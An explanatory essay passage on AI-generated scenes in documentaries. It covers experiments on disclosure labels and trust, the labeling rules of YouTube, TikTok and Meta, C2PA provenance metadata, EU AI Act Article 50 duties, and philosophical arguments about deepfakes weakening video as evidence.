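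The harm was real but very small. The instructions may have encouraged it, because participants had to identify false claims and may have treated the label as a clue. The team also couldn't find enough true posts with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false ones. Still, true claims with AI images are the most important category for documentaries, because they include generated scenes of real events. The result suggests that a label can make some viewers doubt that a depicted event happened. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a British experiment, found that labels produced a similar doubt about written material but had few other effects.

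Other results suggest that warnings can instead make people trust unlabeled material less. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning didn't make people more likely to think the video was fake, but it made them less willing to rely on it, even when it was real. They recommend avoiding general warnings. In Spearing's first-hand comparison of witness introductions, warned participants also found the accompanying voiceover less reliable. Perhaps people trust unlabeled items more when they think somebody has checked every item, and less when they have only a vague alert to go on. If so, an opening notice that "some scenes" use AI is a poor choice for a documentary. "Every AI-generated shot has a mark in the corner" would be better, if it is true. Editors could use the Archival Producers Alliance's cue sheet to check that every such shot is marked.

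### What disclosure costs the maker

Labels affect trust in the people who use them, separately from belief in the content. The main evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments on AI use by supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. In every experiment, people trusted those who disclosed their AI use less than those who didn't. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that AI had helped with grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18 percent when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20 percent.

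Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though it fell less among people who liked technology. It still fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, such as by noting that a human had reviewed the output.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a later article by Schilke and Reimann, traces the loss of trust through a series of judgments. People first see the use of AI as untypical for that kind of work, then suspect that the person put in less effort, and then doubt that the result is authentically that person's own. This fits the reception of *14th*, whose critics mostly complained about laziness and disrespect rather than deception. Documentary makers may have more to lose than accountants, since audiences value their work partly for the effort of finding real material.

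Results from journalism are similar but less uniform. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Toff and Simon in which readers trusted news articles less when a label attributed them to AI, but didn't consider them less accurate or less fair. Trusting News' *New research*, done with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland, found that people bring a general discomfort with AI to any disclosure they read. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of 40 news readers, a detailed disclosure lowered trust but a one-line disclosure didn't. Both made readers more likely to check the sources, which is arguably the purpose of disclosure.

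These experiments measure how much people trust somebody, but a fall in trust isn't always bad. If viewers trust a director less after learning that her most powerful scene is synthetic, they may have trusted her too much before. The loss is clearly unfair only when the work is as reliable as they had thought.

### The honest maker's dilemma

A filmmaker who labels a scene may therefore lose some of the audience's trust and still leave many viewers with the false impression the label was meant to prevent, while one who dishonestly says nothing keeps that trust, at least for a while. This is a problem for voluntary norms. One creator LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to extend images for a magazine layout without disclosing it, partly out of worry that people would see the label and scroll past.

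No single experiment described here has shown both halves of the dilemma. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants didn't rate whoever made the video, and Schilke and Reimann's didn't watch a misleading scene. The viewers who trust a director less for using AI may mostly be the ones who discount the scene, while those who still believe it may not mind the AI. If so, the dilemma is milder than it looks.

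A common argument for disclosure is that hiding AI use damages trust more if it is discovered. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. Long and colleagues tested this in December 2024 with 1,500 Americans and four health posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). As far as the team knew, the posts were made without AI, so any difference came from what participants read about them. Disclosure from the start lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, with little sign of harm to trust in the agency. Another group saw the posts without a label and then read that journalists had discovered the CDC's undisclosed use of AI. They rated the agency half a point less trustworthy than people who had been told from the start.

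That study also reports that early disclosure made people learn 17 percent less from the posts. The figure appears to be a drop in the odds of a correct answer, rather than in the share of questions answered correctly. Participants got about 79 percent of the questions right on average, and from there a 17 percent drop in the odds lowers the share by only about three percentage points.

The risk of exposure gives filmmakers a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose disclosure would lower viewers' trust by two points and exposure would lower it by five. Staying silent would then lose less trust on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 40 percent. Viewers learned about the AI use in *Roadrunner* because its director told an interviewer, and in *What Jennifer Did* because the hands looked wrong. Better software will make such visible errors rarer, so fear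 of exposure will give filmmakers less reason to disclose, though they would still owe their audience the truth.

Explaining why the production used AI is a more promising reply. Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, showed 1,171 people news images with different disclosures. People responded better when the newsroom explained that it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it cited lower costs or only stated that the image was AI-generated. All the generated images still led to less trust in the news organization and less acceptance of AI in journalism than real photographs did. This is consistent with the hostile reaction to the Letby film, where the stated reason for using AI was anonymity.

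The comparison with real photographs is less discouraging for a reenactment, because no photograph of the event exists. The equivalent of the privacy explanation might be "Nobody filmed this argument." But the explanation has to give the real reason, which for *Killer Kings* was cost, and cost did worse than privacy in the experiment.

Small changes in wording don't seem to be enough. In the CDC experiment, "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI". The definitions that helped Altay and Gilardi's readers worked by assuring them that AI had done very little, which the makers of a fully generated scene can't honestly claim. LeeYouk tested a more elaborate approach with 15 creators and 15 viewers. Creators marked the generated regions of a picture and stated the purpose of each change. Viewers used this information, but they didn't always trust what a picture showed when they liked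 its disclosure. This is encouraging because people can appreciate a filmmaker's candor and still doubt the scene.

Filmmakers can also label the real footage. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues found in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* that labels recording where an image came from increased trust in news sites. A caption such as "home video, 2009" under a genuine recording is easy to add, and viewers then don't have to infer anything from the absence of an AI label.

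### From short clips to a feature documentary

None of these experiments used a feature documentary. The closest was the Dartmouth test for *Welcome to Chechnya*, which varied the disguise, not the label. Most of the others used still images, text, or videos of two minutes or less, and the participants were usually paid to answer questions online.

Some of the differences suggest that labels would have less effect in a real film. Viewers don't see a warning on its own for five seconds, and a label reading "AI-generated" doesn't tell them that the content is probably false. They also have ninety minutes to come to care about Maria. Other differences suggest a stronger effect. Filmmakers can explain their methods at length, repeat the label, and include the brother's denial. Viewers also know that the brother is real, so they are less likely to answer as if he were a character in a story.

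The trust penalty is harder to predict. People who choose a documentary by a director they admire may be more forgiving than strangers rating an imaginary designer, or they may feel more betrayed. In an older study, Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb profiles attributed either to AI or to a human writer. According to Mitrevska's team, the attribution to AI lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. Almost every documentary with generated scenes also mixes AI-generated and other material, so labels may lower trust there too.

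It is also harder to judge whether viewers' beliefs are mistaken in a documentary. John Carter's confession was worthless as evidence, so any influence it had on warned viewers was a mistake. But Maria's scene is based on the testimony of someone who was there, so viewers who believe part of it after reading the label may be right to do so. They are mistaken only to the extent that the scene makes them believe more than her testimony justifies.

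The missing study would measure that addition by randomly assigning viewers to different versions of one feature documentary. In one version, viewers would only see Maria describe the quarrel to the camera. The others would depict the quarrel with actors, unlabeled generated footage, generated footage labeled "AI-generated", or generated footage with the longer label that mentions her account and her brother's disagreement. Afterwards, viewers would report what labels they remembered, whether they thought a camera had recorded the quarrel, what they believed the brother did, and how much they trusted the director and the film's genuine archive footage. If people who saw the labeled scene judged the brother more harshly than people who only heard Maria describe it, the generated footage would have done harm that the label didn't prevent.

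Such a study would be expensive. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions, researchers need about 175 people per version, or 875 in total, each watching a whole film. They should also question everybody again some weeks later. Clark and Lewandowsky asked their questions immediately after the video, too soon to test the Los Angeles Times's old prediction that viewers would remember the scene longer than the disclaimer.

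## Labels required by platforms and by EU law

The big platforms and the European Union now require labels on much of the AI-generated material that depicts real people. Their rules bind far more people than any broadcaster's handbook does. Filmmakers who sell to PBS or the BBC have to satisfy a standards department, but those who upload to YouTube don't, nor do people who post clips from somebody else's film.

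### What uploaders have to declare

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose when they use AI to "meaningfully alter or generate photorealistic content". It lists three situations that matter to documentary makers: making a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, altering footage of a real event or place, and generating a realistic scene that didn't occur. The Archival Producers Alliance's list of cases that need extra diligence is almost identical. If the Alliance borrowed its list from a platform, that would explain why the list includes invented events, since platforms that host pranks and fiction need rules for them.

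Maria's director cannot rule out all three just because the quarrel occurred and Maria said those words. YouTube's general requirement covers photorealistic AI content whether or not the event was real, and the model also added gestures that nobody remembers anyone making.

TikTok's guidelines that took effect in September 2025 require a label on AI-generated or "significantly edited" content that shows realistic-looking people or scenes. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, reproduces them. Significant editing includes cutting phrases to change their meaning and rearranging clips, so an editor who splices an interviewee's answer to reverse its meaning must label the content even without using AI. *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, published by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in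 companies' terms, shows that the basic requirement was still in place on 25 September 2026.

Meta words its rule more loosely. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, it "may require" a label on photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that someone created or altered digitally, with or without AI. Users don't have to declare still images, although Meta's systems may label them anyway. A user could therefore post the disputed photographs of Jennifer Pan on Instagram without declaring them, but an animated version might need a label.

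| | YouTube | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the uploader declares | "AI use" setting during upload | TikTok's own label, or a clear caption, sticker or watermark | "AI info" label |
| Main exemptions | Unrealistic scenes, beauty filters, color changes, sharpening, cloning one's own voice | Small edits, artistic styles such as anime, generic computer voices | Still images, cartoon-like video |
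| Possible penalties | A label the creator can't remove, removal of the video, suspension from the revenue program | Removal, restriction, or a label that TikTok adds | "Penalties", without details |

YouTube exempts sharpening and upscaling from disclosure as minor edits, though they can mislead people as badly as the enhanced still from Minneapolis did. The exemption should exclude such cases, because it requires that a minor edit not mislead viewers about "what actually happened". But the uploader decides whether an edit is misleading, and someone who believes the software has restored a blurry picture will answer "No" to the disclosure question in good faith.

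The penalties are also milder than they look, because YouTube directs them at creators who "consistently" fail to disclose. A single unlabeled clip may go unpunished. YouTube promises that disclosure won't reduce a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money, but it can promise this only for its own systems. Viewers who see the label may still lose trust in the maker.

### Whether consent or documentary purpose changes anything

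YouTube's and Meta's pages on their labeling rules list no exception for documentary work or for a subject's consent. The closest is YouTube's exemption for people who clone their own voice for voiceovers or dubs. A director could use it to narrate a film with a clone of her own voice, but it wouldn't clearly cover *On Top*, where the rebuilt voice belongs to the film's subject, not the uploader.

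That is a sensible position for labels, since neither consent nor a serious purpose helps viewers tell a generated scene from a recording.

TikTok's guidelines ban the use of a private figure's likeness without consent, even in labeled content. Private figures are all people under 18 and every adult without a significant public role. Maria has agreed to the scene but her brother hasn't, so the director can't post the quarrel on TikTok with his generated face in it, even if she labels it. She could post a version that keeps him out of the frame.

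TikTok gives public figures narrower protection. It bans AI content that misleads about a matter of public importance, such as content showing a public figure "linked to criminal behavior" or taking a political stance they haven't taken. A moderator might mistake a generated scene of a minister accepting a bribe for banned content, even if the scene follows a court record line by line. Citing the record on screen would be the filmmaker's best defense.

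Elsewhere in the same guidelines, TikTok makes allowances for documentaries, such as those that report on animal abuse or dangerous challenges. The section on AI allows only "humor or art", and its examples are a spoof, a meme and a TikTok dance. A documentary maker can call the film art, but these examples suggest the rule wasn't written for documentaries like *Welcome to Chechnya*. TikTok's rules would at least let such a filmmaker use a volunteer's face with permission and a label.

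### Where viewers find the label

YouTube puts its label on the video player when AI content is photorealistic. For animated or unrealistic content, the label may appear only in the description, which viewers have to expand. The label applies to the whole upload. If the director puts her ninety-minute film on YouTube with a 40-second generated scene, the label doesn't show which scene was generated, so viewers still need the film's own caption.

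Meta's platforms place the "AI info" label according to what AI did. The label appears on the post itself if the file carries a signal that AI created the content, but only in a menu if the signal indicates that AI modified it. This rule suits a photograph with adjusted colors. It suits face replacement poorly, because replacing a face modifies a real recording but can mislead people just as much as a fully generated scene.

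Meta's own figures suggest that very few people would look in the menu. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that from 1 to 29 October 2024, labels on Facebook appeared more than 380 billion times and led to more than 26 million clicks or similar actions, about one for every 15,000 views. Instagram's rate was similar, with over a trillion views and 60 million actions. The rate was much higher on Threads, by far the smallest of the three platforms, at about one in 300.

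Meta counts a view whenever the label loads on the screen, so the figures can't show how many people read it. Many may have read "AI info", understood it and scrolled on. But when the label is in a menu, people can't read it until they open the menu, and those who rarely tap a visible label have even less reason to look for a hidden one.

### How provenance metadata works

Platforms don't rely entirely on uploaders. They also read provenance metadata, the machine-readable record of how a file was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and its records go by the name Content Credentials. In outline, they work like this:

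1. When a camera or an AI tool creates a file, it writes a set of statements about it, such as the name of the software, the time, and the fact that a model generated the picture.
2. The software computes a hash of the content. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the data, and changing even one pixel produces a different string.
3. The software signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. A certificate links that key to a company or device, so others can check who signed.
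4. If an editor changes the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers back to the old one. A finished film can then list a generated scene among its ingredients.
5. A platform that receives the file recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If both match, it reads the statements and can apply a label.

A valid credential shows who made the statements and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the event happened. Even if the record for Maria's scene correctly named the video model and the date, it would contain nothing about where her brother stood in 2009.

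The larger weakness is that anyone can remove the credentials. The signature exposes someone who changes the picture and keeps the old credentials, but not someone who deletes them. Credentials can also be lost without any bad intent, because platforms usually convert an upload into new files for different screens and connection speeds, and the credentials survive only if the platform carries them over. A screen recording also lacks the original's credentials because it is a new file.

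TikTok says it was the first video-sharing platform to adopt the standard. Goldman (2024), in *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe’s Content Credentials*, reported the decision in May 2024, just after fake pictures of Katy Perry at the Met Gala spread widely. Eighteen months later, TikTok acknowledged in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) that such labels "may be removed when content is reuploaded or edited elsewhere" and called this a common problem in the industry. It gave no figure for how often this happens, but the admission carries some weight because TikTok has invested in the standard. Meta also warns users that some AI content lacks the information needed to identify it.

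TikTok planned to add an invisible watermark to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads with Content Credentials. The watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture itself, so it is harder to strip than metadata attached to the file. Only TikTok can read it, which makes it harder to remove but also means other platforms can't use it when the video is reposted there.

By November 2025, TikTok had labeled 1.3 billion videos using metadata, creators' declarations and detection software. C2PA put the total at over 3 billion pieces of content when TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026. Nobody can work out what share of AI videos TikTok catches without a count of those it missed.

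Metadata can also put an honest filmmaker at a disadvantage. YouTube may automatically label a video that contains C2PA metadata, and the creator can't remove that label. If Maria's director keeps the generated scene's credentials in her final file, YouTube may permanently label a film that is more than 99 percent genuine. If she exports the file without them, she keeps some control over the label. Most directors won't strip metadata for that reason alone, but the rule would work better if the platform could label only the 40 generated seconds.

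### Maria's scene without the film's label

Suppose the director does everything right. On the streaming service, a caption stays in the lower left corner throughout the scene: "AI-generated from Maria's account. Her brother remembers it differently." The production has kept the Content Credentials in its master copy.

A viewer records the 40 seconds from a laptop screen, and the new file has no credentials. He crops the widescreen picture to fit an upright phone, which keeps about 32 percent of its width. If he crops to the middle, the corner caption is gone. He adds the words "look how he treats his own sister" and uploads the clip to TikTok.

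TikTok's rules require him to label it. But he may have come in halfway through the film and think it is a home video, or he may know what it is and not care. TikTok's detection software might recognize the footage and add a label, but that would restore only the "AI-generated" part of the film's caption. If the software misses it, the clip won't get TikTok's watermark either, because it wasn't made with TikTok's tools and didn't come with credentials.

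Under its guidelines, TikTok also keeps realistic-looking content out of its main recommendation feed if the content isn't yet confirmed as AI but could "cause harm to private figures". This safeguard depends on someone suspecting that the clip is AI-generated, and a moderator is very unlikely to suspect a plausible family argument in an ordinary kitchen.

The brother himself is more likely to get the clip taken down, because he can report that it uses his likeness without his consent and doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled. By then other users may have copied it to Instagram and YouTube, where he would have to start again under different rules. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, recommended in 2024 that Meta apply a label to every identical copy of a video. That helps with exact reposts, but not with copies that have a new crop and caption.

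Filmmakers can make a label harder to lose by placing the caption near the bottom center, where a vertical crop is likely to keep it, and leaving it on screen for the whole scene. They can also put the disclosure in the audio. If Maria says in voiceover, "This is how I remember it. My brother tells it another way," the line survives cropping and screen recording, though someone can still deliberately mute it.

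### Why an uploader may keep quiet

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model the choice facing creators who live off their viewers' attention. Call the full value of a piece of work *v*. Viewers who see an AI label value it at only a fraction of that, *f*. If the creator hides the AI and the platform exposes it, viewers cut the value again by a factor *k*, and the platform may add a penalty, *p*. The platform catches hidden AI with probability *β*. Production costs and the platform's commission rate are the same either way, so the comparison comes down to this:

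- Disclosing earns *fv*.
- Hiding earns *β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v* on average.

Disclosing pays better when *β* is greater than (1 − *f*)*v* / [(1 − *fk*)*v* + *p*].

Suppose a video is worth 100 to viewers who don't know it uses AI. A label would cut that value to 70, and discovery of unlabeled AI use would cut it to 35, half the labeled value. If the platform imposes no penalty and the chance of discovery is 40 percent, the unlabeled video is worth 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 100 = 74 on average, more than the labeled one. At 50 percent, its average value falls to 67.5, so disclosure is better. The break-even chance of discovery is 30/65, or about 46 percent. A penalty worth 35 would lower it to 30 percent.

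The result depends heavily on how much viewers mind AI. If exposure still halves the value and there is no penalty, the break-even points are:

| Value of the work with an AI label | Chance of exposure above which disclosure pays |
|---|---|
| 90% of full value | 18% |
| 70% | 46% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 30% | 82% |

Wu and colleagues assume that platforms identify AI content correctly more than half the time, so a creator in the 70 percent row should always disclose. They also cite evidence that detectors often score below 80 percent, so a creator in the bottom row should hide the AI even from a good detector. However, the detector studies they cite tested AI-written text, and detectors may do better or worse on generated video. The assumption that platforms are right more than half the time is optimistic for a cropped screen recording without metadata.

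In the model, creators whose viewers dislike AI most avoid it, those whose viewers hardly mind use it and disclose it, and those in between have the most to gain from hiding it. Labels would therefore tend to appear on work whose viewers care least about them. The reception of *14th* and the Lucy Letby film suggests that documentary audiences care a good deal, so the model gives little reason to expect documentary makers who use AI to disclose it voluntarily.

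It fits the man who reposted Maria's quarrel even better. An anonymous account has almost no reputation to lose, so for him *k* is close to 1. With *k* = 1 and *p* = 0, the formula gives a break-even chance of 100 percent, so he never gains by disclosing unless the platform punishes people who don't.

Platforms may not want to punish creators who don't label AI content. In Wu and colleagues' model, a platform takes a share of what creators earn, so it loses money whenever a label drives viewers away. As AI content gets better, the penalty that maximizes the platform's profit eventually falls to zero. This happens when AI content is worth about 1.9 times as much as human work, using the values in their illustrations (60 percent detection, *k* of 0.8, a 30 percent commission, and a production cost of 0.5 for human work worth 1) and assuming AI halves that cost. Beyond that point, the platform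 would earn roughly 7 percent more with no disclosure rule. Creators as a group always earn less under a disclosure rule.

This model is theoretical, with no data on what creators do. It also leaves out the main reason for labels, because its viewers pay more or less attention but never come to believe something false about Maria's brother. It doesn't include regulators or advertisers, who might push a platform to enforce a rule that costs it money. The model does show that a platform's commercial interest in honest labels is conditional and can disappear, whereas the EU's labeling duty doesn't depend on that interest.

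### The duty in Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Since 2 August 2026, paragraph 4 has also required deployers, the professional users, to disclose deep fakes to the public. This duty also applies to deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output, so an American director whose film streams in France should assume that it covers her.

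Maria's scene meets the Act's definition of a deep fake because AI generated it, it resembles real people, and it looks like a recording. It counts even though its script is accurate, because the definition covers material that falsely appears "authentic or truthful", and falsely appearing to be an authentic recording is enough.

Whether a scene is a deep fake under the AI Act is best judged from the pictures without the label. Otherwise, a caption could stop the scene from falsely appearing authentic, and the duty to caption it would vanish as soon as someone complied. Stylization changes the pictures themselves, so an obvious drawing of the quarrel wouldn't be a deep fake. Overt stylization can therefore remove the duty to tell viewers under the AI Act, whereas the PBS rule treats it as one way of telling them.

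The disclosure duty probably covers digital disguises too. A deep fake can depict a person who doesn't exist, so a production can't avoid disclosure by giving a witness an invented face instead of a volunteer's. A short notice that the face is synthetic would meet the duty without revealing who the witness is.

Paragraph 5 requires deployers to give the information in a "clear and distinguishable manner" by the time a person is first exposed to the content. A line in the closing credits, which PBS's 2023 memo accepted, doesn't meet that deadline.

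The subject's consent does not affect the deep fake duty. The only complete exemption is for uses that the law authorizes for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A production company that turns over €2 million a year could be fined at most €60,000, which is enough to wipe out the profit on many documentaries.

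### Whether a documentary qualifies for the lighter duty

The Act relaxes its disclosure rule for deep fakes that form part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme", a list that does not name documentaries. The maker of such a work has to disclose only that it contains AI-made or AI-altered material, and can choose a suitable form that doesn't interfere with showing or enjoying the work.

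There is a decent case for including documentaries, because their makers choose the shots, music and order of events, and most people would call the result creative. The word "analogous" leaves room for regulators to extend the list, and "programme" suggests that legislators were thinking of television as well as gallery art.

But if creative effort were enough, nearly every edited video would qualify and the full duty would apply to almost nothing, so the word "evidently" has to narrow the list. A discreet notice does little harm to viewers of satire and fiction, because they don't take the pictures as a record of what happened. Documentary viewers do, unless something warns them not to, and they are the people the full duty is meant to protect. The Commission's guidelines support this reading, since they include untruthful documentary scenes among the uses likely to mislead.

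An ordinary documentary that presents a generated scene as what happened should therefore follow the full disclosure duty. So should news reports, which have no plausible claim to a lighter one. Makers of openly experimental films have a better claim. *About a Hero* looks evidently artistic, with its AI-generated Werner Herzog and its disclosure in the opening scene, and the title of *Deepfaking Sam Altman* tells viewers about the deepfake.

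The concession depends on the character of the whole work, so even a photorealistic deep fake gets the lighter duty in an obvious satire, while a satirical scene in a sober investigation may not. *Musk* is hard to place because its simulated interview is ironic but the rest of the film makes factual claims. Since the avatar has an oversized head, the film's makers might do better to argue that it isn't a deep fake.

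This matters less than filmmakers may fear, because the lighter duty still requires disclosure and, on a plain reading, the deadline in paragraph 5 also applies to it. The lighter duty mainly gives the maker more freedom over the form of disclosure, such as using a card before the scene instead of a mark over the actors' faces. Under the Act's preamble, it is also subject to safeguards for the rights of third parties. Maria's brother is a third party, so even if the film counted as evidently artistic, a notice too faint to protect him would be hard to defend.

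### The Code of Practice and its icon

The Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 that explains how to meet these duties. Six independent experts drafted it, with input from more than 180 companies, associations and other groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act once it has been approved as adequate by the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives.

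Munch (2026) summarizes the code's commitments in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Deployers who sign agree to use an icon or label, possibly with an acronym, and to place it where people will notice it at once under normal conditions. They must embed it in the content unless the platform or player can lay it over the picture. A spoken disclosure can supplement the visible one. For evidently artistic and similar works, signatories agree to a disclosure that doesn't interfere with enjoyment or normal commercial use.

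The Code also encourages signatories to join a task force that will develop a common EU icon. A shared icon would need no translation and could become as familiar as an age rating. But it would give viewers less information than almost any caption, so a documentary maker should treat it as the legal minimum and put a fuller caption beside it.

Under the Act, publishers don't have to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest if a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. Munch notes that media companies that sign the Code can rely on their existing editorial procedures to meet this condition. The exception covers only text, so a broadcaster's standards department can approve an AI-written summary without a label, but it can't exempt the generated quarrel.

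The other half of the Code covers companies that provide AI systems. They agree to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, to offer a tool that checks whether content is AI-generated, and to test both before putting a system on the market. The Code also encourages them to build an optional button that adds a visible label. This would help filmmakers who forget to add one, but someone who wants to deceive can choose not to use it.

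### Who owes a label on the reposted clip

The man who posted the clip of Maria's quarrel probably doesn't have to label it under Article 50. He recorded a screen rather than generating the scene with AI, and even if he had used AI, the Act doesn't treat people as deployers when they act in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A platform that only distributes the clip isn't a deployer either, according to Reed Smith. The director is a deployer, but she labeled her film. A clip can therefore reach millions of Europeans without its label even though nobody has broken the deep fake rule.

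Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, fills part of this gap. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, and it lists prominent marking of realistic fakes among the measures they can take. The duty is to manage risk across a whole service, so it doesn't guarantee a label on any particular clip.

Other countries divide the labeling duty differently. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places it on businesses that offer AI products and services. China's labeling measures, in force since September 2025, also require platforms to check uploads for hidden marks and label any uploads that contain them.

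## Trust in video as evidence

A stranger who sees Maria's quarrel without its label may form a false opinion of her brother. If the stranger later learns that software made the clip, he may also hesitate to believe the next video he sees, even a genuine one. He would then have lost some evidentiary trust, the readiness to accept a recording as evidence that what it shows happened.

Viewers came to trust recordings partly because what a camera captures depends on what is in front of it, as Walton and Currie argued in different ways. Faking a video also took so much time and money that few people tried. Cameras still work the same way, but generative AI lets people fake videos with little time or money, so viewers have less reason to assume that the video they are watching came from a camera.

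### How recordings keep people honest

People learn most of what they know about public events from what others tell them. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings keep this testimony reliable.

Recordings sometimes show that a statement was false. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his office revealed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone. He said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, and soon had to resign.

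Recordings also discourage false statements, even when nobody checks them. People who describe a public event know that somebody may have filmed it, so even dishonest people have a reason to be careful. Rini suspects that this effect is more important than correction, but it is harder to verify because nobody can count the lies people decided not to tell.

She fears a series of what she calls backstop crises, in which a public figure dismisses a damaging recording as a deepfake and nobody can settle the matter. After enough of them, people would trust a recording only as much as they trust whoever made it, as they do with a painting, and speakers would worry less about being recorded. A similar dispute arose in late 2018, when Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared on video after a stroke. The video was probably genuine, but some opponents claimed it was machine-generated, and the accusation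 contributed to a failed coup.

Video has long backed up photographs, but nothing comparable backs up video. This is Rini's best reply to the objection that people have known about Photoshop for decades without ceasing to believe one another. When a 2019 photograph seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, for example, a journalist looked for the video. Rini also recalls that in 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, saying that no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which were convincing because nobody could have faked a matching pair overnight. A campaign could now claim that both videos were faked.

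Rini limits her claim to public events, since most people don't expect to be recorded at home. A family quarrel in 2009 never had this protection. If a generated version of it circulates as a home video, the brother has only his word to counter it, because there is no other recording.

### How much a video tells viewers when fakes are common

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. Roughly, a video carries information about an event if the video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. Convincing fakes narrow that difference. Fallis told Axios in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that if fakes become cheap and easy to make, videos will be "no more probative, than a drawing".

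An invented example shows how this works. Suppose 1,000 officials face accusations of bribery, and 100 of them are guilty. Hidden cameras filmed 20 of the guilty ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that fakers target only innocent officials and that viewers can't tell a fake from a recording. Without a video, a viewer should be 10 percent confident that a given official is guilty. With one, by Bayes' rule, the viewer's confidence should equal the share of such videos that are genuine:

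confidence = genuine videos / (genuine videos + fake videos)

| Innocent officials with a convincing fake | Fake videos | Share of videos that are fake | Confidence that the official on screen is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 4% | 96% |
| 1% | 9 | 31% | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 69% | 31% |
| 20% | 180 | 90% | 10% |

In the bottom row, a video exists for a fifth of the guilty and a fifth of the innocent. Seeing one leaves the viewer's estimate of guilt at 10 percent, the same as after the accusation alone, so the video is no better as evidence than the drawing in Fallis's comparison. Much of the loss in evidential value occurs at lower rates of faking. When fakers target one innocent official in a hundred, nearly a third of the videos are false, because innocent officials far outnumber guilty ones.

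The possibility of fakes weakens a video much less when there is other evidence. If bank records had already narrowed the group to officials who were as likely guilty as innocent, the same 1 percent rate of fakes would leave the viewer about 95 percent confident of guilt.

Not everyone expects the outcomes in the lower rows to occur. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) accepts that deepfakes produce more false positives but argues, using a model of animal signaling, that the threat may still be negligible. An animal that sometimes flees from a false alarm can be better off than one that ignores every alarm. This is a fair reason not to dismiss all video, but a fake can still harm the innocent official it depicts.

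### Trust in people as well as pictures

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, objects that people never relied on the image alone. Rini compares watching a recording to seeing for oneself, so having to trust its maker would be a change in kind. Habgood-Coote thinks viewers already trusted a community of photographers, editors and publishers to follow certain norms, much as someone who reads a thermometer trusts the people who designed and maintained it. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who argues that digital editing caused no catastrophe in news photography because manipulation there "is unprofessional, and is punished". On this view, deceptive deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat less reliable, but they don't destroy a special kind of knowledge.

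In 1869, after the trial of a man who sold photographs of supposed ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph any longer. In 1871 Eugène Appert illustrated the crimes of the Paris Commune by photographing actors and replacing their heads with those of real communards. Some footage presented as naval battles of the 1898 Spanish-American War showed toy boats. News photography became more trustworthy afterwards, as journalists built a professional identity around facts and turned "faker" into an insult.

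Habgood-Coote describes deepfakes as laborious to make and mostly unconvincing, citing a 2022 fake of Volodymyr Zelensky whose head sat off-center on his neck. That description is now out of date, but his main argument does not depend on it. In the bribery example, the rate of fakes depends on who publishes the videos as well as on what software can do. A newspaper that fires anyone who fakes a picture might belong in the 0.1 percent row and an anonymous account in the 5 percent row, even though both can use the same video model. Viewers should then be 96 percent confident in the newspaper's video and 31 percent confident in the anonymous account's, even if both look equally convincing.

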